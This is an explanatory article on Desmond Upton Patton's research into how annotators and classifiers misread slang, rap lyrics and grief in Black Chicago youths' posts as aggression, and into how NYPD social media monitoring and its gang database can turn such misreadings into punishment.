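# Desmond Upton Patton on AI misreading Black youth and on digital policing

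## Who is Desmond Upton Patton, and what did he find in young people's posts?

Desmond Upton Patton is an American social work scholar who studies how young people of colour deal with violence and grief on social media. He argues that software and police officers often misread what Black teenagers post, mistaking slang, a rap lyric or a message to a dead friend for a threat, and that police who monitor social media then act on the mistake. His evidence comes largely from Chicago, and much of it consists of tweets by one teenage girl and the people who wrote to her.

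Patton grew up in Gastonia, North Carolina, studied anthropology and political science, and trained as a social worker at the University of Michigan. For his doctorate at the University of Chicago, which he finished in 2012, he studied how high-achieving young Black men at a school on the city's West Side coped with the violence around them. Twitter helped these students spot brewing conflicts and stay away from them, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Social work meets social media*. He went on to teach at Michigan and then Columbia, and moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022. His research group, SAFElab, says it began at Columbia, though Patton dates it to his years at Michigan. The Penn School of Social Policy & Practice page *Desmond Upton Patton, PhD, MSW* lists appointments in social policy, communication and psychiatry, along with seats on advisory councils at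 Spotify, TikTok and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras.

Many of the posts he studies are in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent rules. For example, "She be working" means that she works regularly, whether or not she is working now. The software he writes about is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new posts into categories. People called annotators supply the labels, so the classifier learns their misunderstandings. Patton's argument centres on false positives, in which the classifier marks a harmless post as aggressive.

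### Internet banging

In September 2012 someone killed a young Chicago rapper who had been feuding with another rapper and had tweeted his location. Patton found plenty of press coverage of such cases but almost no research. In *Internet banging*, Patton, Eschmann and Butler (2013) adapted the term "gang banging" to describe how people who appear to belong to gangs use Twitter, Facebook and YouTube to advertise their gang, boast about or announce violent acts, and trade information about rivals.

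Patton and his co-authors thought that, unlike most cyberbullying, the behavior they studied did not stay online. They explained it through changes in hip hop. Rappers once had to live up to their lyrics, they argued, but after the murders of Tupac Shakur and Biggie Smalls in the 1990s, rappers began settling disputes on record, and tough lyrics no longer proved that a rapper was tough. Social media then became the place where young men showed their toughness or exposed others as fakes. Patton and his co-authors traced the need to look tough to the factory closures that began in the late 1960s and left many men in the cities without work.

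The argument was conceptual and relied on newspaper reports and a handful of viral videos. The authors said that nobody had tested the link with hip hop and that there was no evidence the behaviour was only male or only African American, although they built the whole account around Black men. One passage anticipates Patton's later work. It describes how new gang members brag about crimes they may not have committed, and how outsiders who imitate gang members post things that others take as personal threats. Patton has since dropped the term "internet banging" because he thinks it blames individuals and leaves out structural racism and the platforms' responsibility.

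### Gakirah Barnes's account

Gakirah Barnes grew up in Woodlawn, on Chicago's South Side. Her father was killed in a shooting before her first birthday. She opened her Twitter account in December 2011 and had posted more than 27,000 tweets by the time she died. She was killed at 17 on 11 April 2014, in a shooting that also injured two men, according to the Gun Violence Archive, which logs shootings in the United States. Chicago police called her a gang member, and she called herself one too. According to street rumours that the press repeated, she had shot or killed as many as 20 people, but Patton (2022) acknowledged in *Examining Violence and Black Grief on Social Media* that it is unclear whether any of this is true.

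Patton, Lane and colleagues (2016), in *Gang violence on the digital street*, studied the account from 29 March 2014, the day a Chicago police officer shot dead one of Barnes's close friends, to 17 April, about a week after her own death. They used a commercial tracking service to collect the tweets she wrote and those that contained her username, removed retweets and music promotions, and read the remaining 408 by hand. They then identified the five people who wrote to her most and gathered 2,142 more tweets from the two weeks around her death. They used Barnes's real name because newspapers already had, but altered her contacts' posts so that nobody could find them with a search engine.

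In the tweets they saw the hostility between groups, retaliation and pursuit of status that criminologists describe in street gangs. They also noticed that people often named streets, but the meaning of these posts was already uncertain. They allowed that claiming a block might either draw rivals into a fight or persuade them to stay away. They also conceded that their data could not tie any threat to a particular act of violence.

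Patton went to computer scientists because reading by hand was too slow to get through 27,000 tweets, let alone those of everyone Barnes knew. In *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), Patton, McKeown and colleagues set out to build a classifier to sort the tweets. Existing tools were poorly suited to the tweets, which combined Twitter shorthand, AAVE and the vocabulary of particular Chicago gangs. So the team hired two young men of colour from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence to translate 800 tweets. For each tweet, the men wrote down their first reaction, the tone and what the words meant, and they interpreted the emoji where they could see them.

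Patton and two social work students used these translations to draw up 26 categories and later combined them into three, which the lab went on to call aggression, loss and other. The two students then labelled a test set. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The authors called that moderate. Even with training and local translations, the two students disagreed fairly often about which category a tweet belonged in.

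SAFElab started from the same account again for a later study of gun pictures, gathering 1,851 images from Barnes and her network, according to the lab's *Publications* page. As a result, the lab knows one circle of young people unusually well, and much of what Patton reports about Chicago is based on one girl's contacts.

### Loss, then aggression

The team read the tweets in order and repeatedly saw mourning come before threats. Patton gave an example in a 2017 essay for The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence. Barnes grieved for a friend one morning and less than ten minutes later promised revenge on gang rivals, even though news reports suggested the friend had died in a confrontation with police.

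Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018) tested the pattern statistically in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, a short paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. They analyzed 2,256 tweets from 235 users, drawn from Barnes and her network and from the recent tweets of 14 people in close contact with the original users. The labels "loss" and "aggression" were both broad. Loss included grief, trauma, sadness and any mention of death or imprisonment, while aggression included insults, threats and any mention of physical violence.

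The authors ran two analyses. In the first, they counted how often one label followed another in each user's consecutive tweets within 24 hours, then shuffled the order of the tweets 1,000 times to estimate what chance alone would produce. Aggressive tweets followed aggressive tweets, and loss followed loss, far more often than in the shuffled data. Switches between loss and aggression were not significantly more common than chance in either direction (the p-values were 0.217 and 0.995, where a value under 0.05 would count as evidence). This test shows that moods persist from one tweet to the next, but it doesn't support the idea that grief turns into anger.

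That support comes entirely from the second analysis, a regression that predicts how many aggressive tweets a user posts on a given day from the number of loss tweets the same user posted one, two, three and four days earlier:

log(expected aggressive tweets today) = user's baseline + β₁·loss(1 day ago) + β₂·loss(2 days ago) + β₃·loss(3 days ago) + β₄·loss(4 days ago)

A tweet about loss was followed by 13% more aggressive tweets the next day (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 23%) and 21% more the day after that (12% to 30%). From the third day on, there was no detectable effect. This is the source of the "two-day window" that Patton often mentions. Its practical appeal is that it would give a counsellor or outreach worker a day or two to reach somebody who is grieving.

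The effect is real in these data but small. A 21% rise would take a user from one aggressive tweet every five days, or 0.2 a day, to about 0.24 a day. Only 25 of the 235 users ever moved from a loss tweet to an aggressive one, so a fairly small group may account for the result, and the average account contributed about ten tweets. Events offline could also explain the pattern. People in one network often mourn the same death at the same time, and a killing could produce both the grief and, a day or two later, the anger, without the first post contributing to the second. The model has no term for such events. The paper's claim that posting a loss tweet "increases the likelihood" of an aggressive one therefore goes further than this design allows.

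Patton attributes the delay to a social exchange in which someone mourns in public, rivals mock the dead person, and the mourner hits back. He told University of Chicago Magazine that trading insults like this is very common, because looking tough is a way of staying safe. His explanation is plausible and fits exchanges he has read closely, but the 2018 study did not measure replies, so it cannot show whether mockery causes the delay.

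The 2018 study only counted tweets and did not measure violence. This gets lost in retelling. García, in *Desmond Patton and the Science of Being Human*, a university profile, credits a related paper of Patton's with finding that loss on social media "prefigured street violence". *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals*, a later study of grief in Chicago gang territories, repeats the 13% and 21% figures and notes that no research had yet determined how closely aggressive posts and offline violence are related.

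### From threats to grief

Patton nonetheless began with prediction in mind. In October 2015 he told Public Radio Tulsa that if researchers could decode the language of posts, they might alert social workers "before the post becomes an injury or homicide". The following year he was working with the violence prevention organisation Cure Violence on a way to flag threatening messages for its outreach workers, according to the Associated Press' *Professor studies Twitter behavior of killed gang member*. His paper with McKeown ended with a plan to offer the tools to government as well as community groups.

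By about early 2021 he had turned against this. "I realized we were asking the wrong questions of the data," he said in Verizon's *Using AI and the human eye to spot social media posts*, a profile on the company's website. He credited this realization to the young people he had hired as translators. The team would find a post that sounded violent, show it to someone from the neighbourhood, and learn that it meant something else. Some posts were jokes, quoted rap lyrics or promoted a video, and many were about people who had died. Software did no better than the outsiders, and kept marking the N-word as aggressive whatever the speaker meant by it.

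The rest of Barnes's account also changed how Patton saw her. He told García that he had started with a very negative view of her from the news, and then he read how she wrote to her girlfriend and her friends. Everyone uses social media to express themselves and talk to friends, he told the Social Work Podcast (2018), but they do so in different contexts, and a young person who lives with shootings will write about them.

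Patton, a social worker, also argued in the 2022 interview that looking for threats prevents nothing, while grief is "a window into what people need". He added that rage can be a normal part of mourning, and that most research on grief is about white people and covers little of how Black mourners express it. If he is right, his own 2018 categories need another look, because some of the tweets his annotators labeled as aggression would be grief expressed as rage. The two-day pattern would then describe how people mourn, rather than a shift away from mourning.

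Patton tends to say that Barnes's tweets changed his mind, but the published record suggests a slower change. In May 2017, three years after her death and after he had written two papers on her tweets, he wrote in The Trace that "we probably could have predicted" her death from what she posted. That claim is weak because it reads one account backwards from a known ending, and many young people in the same network posted similar things and lived. As late as 2018, he and his co-authors promised to put their social media data in a public repository at Columbia, open to police as much as to anyone else. It was 2019 before he insisted, in University of Chicago Magazine, that his software could not predict crime and was never meant to, which is hard to reconcile with what he had said in 2015. He still believes that an argument online can get somebody killed, but he no longer thinks that searching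 for threats is the way to prevent it.

He has been writing a memoir about this work, *Facing Gakirah*, which he describes as partly a record of his own mistakes. The book was forthcoming soon after he moved to Penn, but his faculty page there does not mention it. Its most valuable addition may be Barnes's mother, who appears in the 2016 case study only through newspaper quotations, where she calls her daughter a "protector". Patton had published several papers about Barnes before he spoke to anyone in her family, and he told García that he was terrified of making the call. He and her mother spoke over several video calls during the pandemic, and she thought the work was important.

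## How do people and software mistake slang, rap and grief for threats?

A harmless post can be marked as a threat because the annotator didn't understand it, because a wrong label stayed in the training data, or because the classifier learned to rely on the wrong words. SAFElab and its computer science partners at Columbia encountered all three problems in the Chicago tweets they studied, most of which came from Gakirah Barnes's network. Much of the evidence comes from papers in which they critique their own earlier work.

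The documented case involving rap is a tweet that Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*. The writer denies killing somebody's friend and claims not to know the person. An outsider would reasonably think this was about a real murder, but the lab's translators recognised a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and colleagues write that lyrics came up regularly and that they would have coded many of them as aggression without the translators. They give no count, and the team caught this one before it did any damage.

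Software has mistaken mourning for aggression. In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018) discuss a tweet in which someone swears repeatedly over the death of a friend and adds a devil emoji. Annotators labelled it loss. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that weighs features such as words and emoji, classified it as aggression. A neural network that also took account of the user's recent tweets correctly classified it as loss.

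Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* that this same neural network associated "da" with aggression. "Da" is "the", spelled the way many AAVE speakers pronounce it.

### What outsiders miss

The two translators, one Black and one Latino, had left gangs and come through a violence prevention programme. At first they left out much of what the researchers needed because they assumed everybody knew it. A social worker had them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gangs until the translators could see which parts needed explaining.

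Their knowledge could make a post look more or less threatening. They explained that clapping hands can stand for gunfire, and that naming your marijuana after a dead rival both insults him and boasts about killing him. They sometimes disagreed. Frey and colleagues concluded that a post may have no single correct reading, and conceded that two people could not speak for a whole community.

The lab later compared outsiders and insiders directly. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, had two social work students and two Black Chicagoans label the same 1,851 tweets with pictures. A violence prevention organisation had picked the Chicagoans, one of whom was an outreach worker there, for their local knowledge. If outsiders generally see threats where there are none, the students should have flagged more aggression. They flagged far less:

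| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Domain expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Domain expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The students and the experts disagreed about aggression on 19% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the experts saw aggression where the students didn't. Hand gestures explained a lot of this. Unlike the experts, the students could not tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which insults the gang. The two groups agreed closely on loss, with a correlation of 0.84 between their labels, so this comparison offers little evidence that trained students mistake mourning for threats.

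This counts against the simple version of Patton's argument but doesn't refute it. The students had spent a week following 20 of the accounts and practised on 100 posts, and their training covered race and the harm a wrong label can do. A police officer or content moderator may have had no such preparation. The two groups may also have used different definitions of aggression, because the lab deliberately gave the experts none. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts erred on the side of caution, since for them a missed threat could mean the death of someone they knew, while the students may have held back for fear of stereotyping. The experts also worked fast and admitted to sometimes ticking the wrong box.

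The students did misread the slang "asl", a phonetic spelling of "as hell", but the confusion involved only seven tweets and concerned drug use rather than threats. One line of the results seems to show students seeing aggression where experts saw none, in 13 tweets containing a form of the N-word. That would fit what Patton says about outsiders. But according to the paper's text, only pictures of joints changed the direction of disagreement, so the result may come from a misplaced minus sign.

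*Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, an earlier paper on the same tweets, has the clearest case of students reading too much into a picture. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) reviewed a tenth of the disputed tweets with domain experts. Most often, the experts had recognised someone in the picture and knew whether that person was dead or in prison. The students had also taken a raised middle finger as disrespect, but the experts considered it neutral.

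### Contextual Analysis of Social Media

SAFElab's answer to these problems is Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM), a procedure that makes annotators find out what a post refers to before they label it. A post that Zhong and colleagues discuss shows what it is for. The writer swears at the system, the state and a police unit, and includes a middle finger and a sad face. Zhong and colleagues give the background and the final label, and CASM would get from one to the other like this:

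1. **First impression.** The annotator writes down what the post seems to mean before looking anything up. With this much swearing, it looks like aggression.
2. **Annotation.** The annotator looks up unfamiliar words and emoji, then checks the writer's other posts, their contacts, the replies and any events the post might refer to. The slang turns out to mean the police drug unit, and the police have recently arrested someone close to the writer on a drug charge.
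3. **Reassessment.** The annotator compares the two readings and records the evidence that changed the first one. The anger now looks like part of the distress over the arrest.
4. **Label.** The post becomes loss, a category that includes the imprisonment of a friend or relative.
5. **Community check.** A second annotator labels the post independently, and a domain expert or an experienced member of the lab settles any disagreement.

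The post also meets the lab's definition of aggression because it insults the police. Annotators had to choose the dominant theme, so the classifier would not learn that the post was both.

In 2020 SAFElab tested whether the extra work improved results by training a support vector machine on CASM labels and comparing it with a model trained on automatically generated labels. The CASM version did better, but this was a fairly weak test because the automatic labels ignored context. A harder test would compare CASM with ordinary hand-labelling by people who know the neighbourhood, which would show whether the five steps add anything to simply hiring the right annotators. Patton and his co-authors also asked whether a classifier that handles context better would help prevent gun violence or do harm.

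### How a mistake survives in the labels

Once several people have labelled a post, someone has to combine their labels into a single answer for the classifier. Blandfort and colleagues counted a tweet as aggressive if even one annotator had called it that, which gave 457 aggressive tweets instead of the 185 that a majority vote would have given. They chose this rule because the system was supposed to pick out posts for a social worker to read, and they preferred a false alarm to a missed warning. As a result, about 60% of the "aggressive" examples were tweets that most annotators had not considered aggressive.

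The students saw the middle finger in photographs as disrespectful and the experts didn't, but one vote was enough for a label. When Blandfort and colleagues looked at which pieces of text counted most towards aggression, the middle finger emoji came first. The two findings are probably connected, but the researchers did not trace the emoji's weight back to particular labels, and an emoji isn't the same as a gesture in a photograph.

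Annotators can agree with each other and still make this kind of error. For the text dataset that Chang and colleagues used, two annotators read each of 3,000 tweets and agreed almost perfectly about aggression (kappa 0.94). Domain experts later reviewed the 329 tweets labelled aggressive and disputed 39 (12%). The original annotators had similar training, and people with similar training can make the same mistakes. Zhong and colleagues nonetheless kept the 39 disputed labels in their experiments so that they could compare their results fairly with the earlier model, which meant that a classifier that correctly recognised one of those tweets as harmless would have been scored as wrong.

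### The English of one network

An obvious remedy is to train software on more AAVE. Chang and colleagues tried this and it didn't help. Their neural network represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, which a program works out from the words that tend to appear nearby. They computed embeddings from several collections of text and compared the resulting classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (how many of the flagged tweets deserve it) with recall (how many of the relevant tweets the classifier finds). These are the averages over aggression, loss and other:

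| Source of the embeddings | Average F1 | F1 for aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 60.5 | 27.9 |
| 1.1 million AAVE tweets | 61.2 | 27.3 |
| 800,000 tweets from the same part of the South Side | 62.5 | 31.3 |
| Random numbers | 62.9 | 29.3 |
| General Twitter | 63.0 | 29.0 |
| About 1 million tweets from the network itself | 67.2 | 37.9 |

The AAVE embeddings did slightly worse than random numbers. Even training on tweets from the right part of Chicago didn't help. Size can't explain this, since the AAVE collection was the largest of the three the team trained on. Chang and colleagues therefore concluded that the network's language was much more specific than AAVE in general. In these tweets, for example, "thirsty" can mean eager to act, and in one case it meant eager to kill. The classifier with local embeddings caught that threat, which the one with general Twitter embeddings missed.

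The local advantage may be slightly overstated, because the million tweets came from the same social circle as the tweets in the test. The classifier could have learned these particular people's habits, and nobody checked whether it would do as well on another group of teenagers a few miles away. Slang also changes quickly, so embeddings built from one year's tweets would go out of date.

Local data also helped software identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Frey and colleagues report that a program the lab adapted with the translators' help was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a standard tool built for Twitter.

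### "A" and "on"

A classifier can give the right answer for a bad reason, and F1 will not reveal it. Zhong and colleagues therefore took the 2018 neural network and looked at which words it relied on. They used a leave-one-out test, which hides one word at a time and measures how far the classifier's confidence drops:

influence of a word = confidence with the word − confidence without it

Suppose the network is 80% confident that a tweet is aggressive, and only 50% confident once "on" is hidden. The influence of "on" is then 30 percentage points. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

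The network had classified 419 tweets as aggressive. Curses and words such as "dead" often had the most influence, as the team expected. But "a" was among the two most influential words in 47 of the tweets and "on" in 75, although neither word is related to aggression. The ranking was fairly stable, since the top word stayed the same in 379 of the 419 tweets when the team removed the least influential word from each and reran the test.

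They then tried to fool the network. They inserted "a" or "on" into the labelled tweets wherever it sounded most natural and kept the 800 most natural results for each word. The network's classification changed from non-aggressive to aggressive for about 3% of the tweets with an added "a" and about 5% of those with an added "on". Domain experts reviewed a mixed sample of real and altered tweets and found 15 of the 18 altered ones natural or at least reasonable, so the effect doesn't depend on gibberish. On a platform with millions of posts, these rates would affect tens of thousands. The team didn't count changes from aggressive to non-aggressive, so it is unclear how often an extra "a" would have had that effect.

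Deleting "a" and "on" would have fixed only the two words they had caught. Instead, Zhong and colleagues asked domain experts to highlight the fewest words that made each tweet aggressive, and the experts could do this for 274 of the 329. The team then trained a new network that gives each word a weight, called attention, and penalised it when its weights differed from the experts' highlights:

total penalty = classification error + 4 × KL(A* ‖ A)

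Here A is the network's own set of weights, and A* divides the weight equally among the highlighted words. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match.

The new network relied on more sensible words. In 69% of the tweets tested, its most influential word was one the experts had highlighted, up from 54% for the 2018 network. Its F1 score for aggression rose only from 41.3 to 43.0, so F1 alone barely distinguishes the two networks.

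The insertion test gave a more mixed result. This is how many of the 800 tweets became aggressive when the team added each word, averaged over repeated runs:

| Added word | 2018 network | New network without highlights | New network with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 27 | 16 | 14 |
| on | 36 | 40 | 23 |
| into | 22 | 27 | 10 |
| of | 19 | 13 | 11 |
| da | 9 | 22 | 12 |
| that | 8 | 13 | 9 |

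The highlights clearly helped, since the same network did better with them on all six words. But the final version did worse than the 2018 network on "that" and on "da", the only dialect spelling in the list. The team had reduced the problem, although University of Chicago Magazine reported that they had "fixed" it.

In the same article, Patton says that the algorithm kept linking "duh", "uh" and "uhn" to aggression, and that these words are tied to AAVE. They aren't in the published list, and a reporter may have misheard "da", "a" and "on". But all English speakers use "a" and "on". The results show that the classifier could call a harmless post aggressive because of a word that meant nothing. They can't show that it treated Black users worse than white ones, because every tweet came from one network of young people in Chicago, with no comparison group.

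### How many flagged posts would be harmless?

Even a much better classifier would raise a lot of false alarms, because aggressive posts are rare. In the text dataset, annotators labelled 329 of 4,936 tweets aggressive, or 6.7%. Assume, purely for illustration, that a classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- aggressive tweets flagged: 0.80 × 329 ≈ 263
- harmless tweets flagged: 0.10 × 4,607 ≈ 461
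- share of flagged tweets that are harmless: 461 ÷ (263 + 461) ≈ 64%

The real classifier produced nearly the same share of false flags, though with different error rates. Chang and colleagues report a precision of 38.3% for aggression, so about 62% of the tweets flagged as aggressive did not have that label. The classifier wrongly flagged only about 5% of the other tweets, half the assumed rate, but it also missed more than half of the aggressive ones. It was much better at recognising loss, with an F1 of 75.9 against 42.0 for aggression, which is a practical argument for Patton's move from threats to grief.

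These tweets also came from a network the lab chose for its connection to gangs. Threats are presumably rarer among teenagers in general. If 1% of posts were aggressive and the assumed rates stayed the same, about 93% of flagged posts would be harmless.

A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well software recognises threats or grief. University of Chicago Magazine reported that the lab's algorithm was 72% accurate for grief, substance abuse and aggression. On the text dataset, a program that labelled every tweet "other" would be right 78% of the time but would miss every threat and every grieving person.

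### Dialect as a shortcut

A team outside SAFElab has since reused some of the Barnes tweets. In *Understanding Lexical Biases When Identifying Gang-Related Social Media Communications*, Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023) tried to find people affected by gang violence so that counsellors and mediators could offer help. They avoided guessing who belonged to a gang, partly because they had tried it and found that profiles were easy to misread. For example, one user's profile had a caption naming a well-known gang and pictures of someone with stacks of money. On a closer look, the user had written in the captions about longing to see that person again, so the pictures may well have shown someone the user missed.

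Murthy and colleagues trained their classifier to distinguish about 48,000 random Chicago tweets from tweets by two teenagers killed in the city, one of them Barnes, and by their contacts. In one version they examined, the words the classifier relied on most were also the most common words in a large collection of AAVE tweets. The design makes this hard to avoid, because a classifier can score well partly by recognising AAVE when nearly all the examples of affected people come from two Black teenagers' circles and the comparison tweets come from the whole city. The researchers called for more work on this before anyone used the classifier in practice. They did not measure how often it wrongly flagged AAVE speakers unaffected by gang violence.

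All of these classifiers are small and old by today's standards, and their error rates can't be carried over to large language models. A model trained on a vast amount of text is more likely to recognise a Lil Durk lyric or to know what "asl" means. It would still have no way of knowing from the post alone that the police had just arrested the writer's friend. To find out whether such models take AAVE for aggression, researchers would need equally harmless posts by AAVE speakers and by other people, which none of these studies had.

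## How does police monitoring turn a misreading into punishment?

In 2017 Patton and five co-authors set out a theory of how a harmless post can end in an arrest, which they called everyday racism in digital policing. In their theory, racial stereotypes that people pick up from ordinary talk and the news shape both whom police watch online and how they read those people's posts. This can happen without openly bigoted officers or any software, though a classifier that mislabels mourning as aggression would make it worse.

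A teenager posts something for friends, such as a picture with a gang's hand sign, and the friends may know that it's a joke, a show of loyalty to the neighbourhood or harmless posturing. Context collapse occurs when the post reaches an audience that lacks this background, in this case the police. Officers fill the gap with what they already believe about young Black men, so they see a group of friends as a gang and a gesture as a threat. They then act on that reading before the teenager has a chance to explain the post. Patton and his co-authors added a feedback loop, in which some young people respond to this treatment by acting tougher, which gives police more to find.

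They compared all this to stop and frisk, the New York Police Department (NYPD) practice of stopping, questioning and searching pedestrians, most of them Black or Latino. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the NYPD's use of it was unconstitutional. Co-author Rose Hackman, a journalist, had asked in the Guardian in 2015 whether online surveillance was the new stop and frisk, and Patton often speaks of a "virtual" or "digital" version. But the authors acknowledged that people know when an officer searches their pockets and don't know when an officer scrolls through their photos, which makes online monitoring much harder to protest against.

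### Jelani Henry and Dylann Roof

The main example is Jelani Henry, a young Black man from Harlem. Police arrested him in 2012 over a shooting near his home, and prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder. He had no convictions. He said that members of a crew called the Goodfellas were his friends but that he took no part in what they did. Prosecutors called him a known member of a violent gang, citing photos and his Facebook "likes" of the crew's posts. A judge denied him bail. Henry refused a plea deal and spent 19 months on Rikers Island, New York's main jail complex, much of it in solitary confinement, before the case ended without a trial.

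Patton and his co-authors wrote that prosecutors dropped the charges without explanation, while The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing* attributes the dismissal to the lack of a speedy trial. Neither account amounts to a finding that police misread his posts. The Nation also reports that police had an eyewitness, which the 2017 paper leaves out, so the "likes" may have done more to support the gang label than to cause the arrest.

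Henry's case also involves a different kind of error from the misreadings of SAFElab's Chicago tweets. If Henry was telling the truth, police mistook friendship for membership, and knowing more AAVE would not have helped them. The published accounts don't mention anyone misunderstanding his slang or taking a lyric literally.

The contrasting example is Dylann Roof, a young white man who murdered nine people at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. He had posted a racist manifesto online, but according to Patton and his co-authors, law enforcement had not been monitoring him. They argued that his race made his posts nearly invisible to police.

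The two cases illustrate the theory but can't test it, because they differ in much more than race. The NYPD was already investigating Henry's neighbourhood and had charged his brother, whereas Roof lived in another state with other police forces. The paper doesn't state how long the manifesto had been public before the attack, which affects whether police had a realistic chance to find it. It presents no new data, describes its framework as "emerging" and calls for empirical research. A proper test would measure how often police flag similar posts by Black and white teenagers, and how often those flags are wrong for each group.

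### When a post counts as a crime

Indictments give firmer evidence of how posts lead to punishment. Lane and Ramirez (2016), in *When status updates become evidence of gang involvement*, examined seven New York gang indictments in which prosecutors alleged 1,281 "overt acts", meaning steps that advance a conspiracy. Of these, 617 (48%) took place on social media. The 2017 paper cites this research twice for the share of indictment evidence drawn from social media, giving the correct 48% in one place and 46% in another. The figure is a share of the allegations in seven gang cases, though one passage in the 2017 paper suggests that it describes New York indictments in general.

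Lane and Ramirez found that prosecutors took posts at face value and treated saying something as doing it. A post could count as an act in furtherance of a crime, an admission of guilt or proof that two defendants were associates. That is risky with people who, as Patton noted in 2013, sometimes brag about crimes they didn't commit.

Prosecutors can also read coded language correctly. In 2013 the Manhattan District Attorney, Cyrus Vance, announced charges against 63 alleged members of three East Harlem gangs whose feud had led to several killings. According to JD Journal (2013), one defendant posted what looked like a remark about a train to anyone who didn't know the local slang, but he was looking for ammunition for a .25 calibre handgun.

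Courts seldom get to decide whether police have read a post correctly. In 2014, after four years of monitoring social media, police raided two public housing developments in West Harlem, and prosecutors indicted 103 people. Truthout reports that 93 of them pleaded guilty, many to avoid the very long sentences they risked under conspiracy charges, which can hold people responsible for what others did. When a defendant pleads guilty, no jury hears another explanation of a post. The pleas can't show how many posts police had misread, because both innocent and guilty defendants had reasons to take a deal.

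The Berkman Klein Center's *Disclosures of NYPD Surveillance Technologies Raise More Questions Than Answers* quotes Patton on interviews with legal aid attorneys whose young Black and brown clients "had been arrested because of their social media profile in some way". He gives no number, and "in some way" could cover anything from a misread lyric to a filmed crime.

Jeffrey Lane, the sociologist behind the 48% figure, spent about three years as an outreach worker in Harlem. His assessment is more mixed than Patton's. He wrote for the American Sociological Association that social media usually helped police catch people responsible for serious gun violence, but in other cases it dragged back young people who were leaving gangs for school, work and family. Henry's older brother Asheem seems to be one of these young people. He had finished high school and started college in New Jersey when prosecutors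 charged him with conspiracy, based partly on pictures posted when he was a minor.

### The New York gang database

Even without a criminal charge, a post can also help put someone on a gang database, a police list of people believed to belong to gangs. The NYPD's list had more than 13,000 active entries in 2025, according to The Legal Aid Society, which is suing to shut it down. It had about 17,500 in 2018. Lowrey (2025) reports in *NYPD Hit With Class Action Claiming Racial Bias In Gang List* that, according to the plaintiffs, some of those listed were as young as 13.

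According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised in the federal judge's ruling, *Memorandum Decision and Order* (Cogan, 2025), 98.58% of the people with active entries in February 2025 were Black or Hispanic. Those groups make up about half the city's population, but fewer than 200 people with active entries were of any other background. The plaintiffs add that the list omits the Proud Boys and the city's Russian and Albanian crime groups.

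Under the current rules, in the NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026), police can list a person in two cases. Either the person admits to membership, to an officer or on their own social media account, or police reasonably believe the person is a member and two independent sources agree. The rules don't define an admission on social media. In 2021 the NYPD said it could consist of language, symbols, pictures or colours, and the plaintiffs argue that a birthday greeting containing the word "gang" was enough. Many young people call their friends "gang", so this is the clearest way for misread slang to lead to a police record. But the plaintiffs give the greeting as an example of what the rules permit, and Cogan does not mention anyone whom police listed because of one.

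Until 2023 police could also list someone who met two looser criteria, such as often wearing a gang's colours, spending time in a "known" gang location, or a category called "other". The NYPD has dropped this option, but the plaintiffs say it kept the people already listed that way in the database.

The NYPD describes an entry in its gang database as an investigative lead that never justifies a stop or arrest by itself. It points out that New York, unlike many states, neither outlaws gang membership nor gives gang members longer sentences. It also denies that the database has a disparate impact on any group. But officers who look up a person's name in the department's main search system can see the name of the gang. One plaintiff says officers looked him up in 2017 after stopping a car in which he was a passenger. He says they then searched his pockets but not the driver's, found a pocketknife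 and held him for twelve hours. He says the charge was later dismissed. Another plaintiff, a musician, says he now avoids writing about subjects that police might connect with gangs.

These are allegations, which a judge must accept as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. On 29 December 2025 Cogan let the case against the city continue. He refused for now to let the three plaintiffs represent everyone on the list, but they can ask again after exchanging some evidence with the city. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plantiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York* still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. Lowrey (2025) reports in *NYPD Urges Dismissal Of Racial Bias Suit Over Gang List* that the city calls the suit "highly speculative" and says it assumes nobody on the list is a gang member.

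The racial figures are strong evidence about whom police list, but they can't show how many entries are wrong. Finding that out would require checking each entry against the evidence for it. The city's police inspector general recommended such an audit in 2023, after finding that officers often gave no supporting information, and the plaintiffs say the NYPD never did it. Cogan's summary also doesn't say that a misread post put any of the three plaintiffs on the list.

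### Searching posts with software

The NYPD's *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026) names ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs as suppliers of software for searching social media. Police use the tools to look for connections between suspects and to keep copies of posts that users might later delete. The tools cover public posts and anything else that a user's privacy settings or habits leave visible to police. The NYPD doesn't seek court approval before using them, but it says the results alone can't justify an arrest or a search warrant.

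An earlier draft of this policy stated that the tools did not use AI or machine learning. The NYPD removed the statement from the final version in February 2026 because, it said, these terms have no standard definition. It made the same change to its rules for the gang database and to its *Media Aggregation Services* (2026). The department no longer rules out that the tools use AI, though the deletions don't prove that they do. Officers must still enter names in the gang database by hand, so software can't add anyone.

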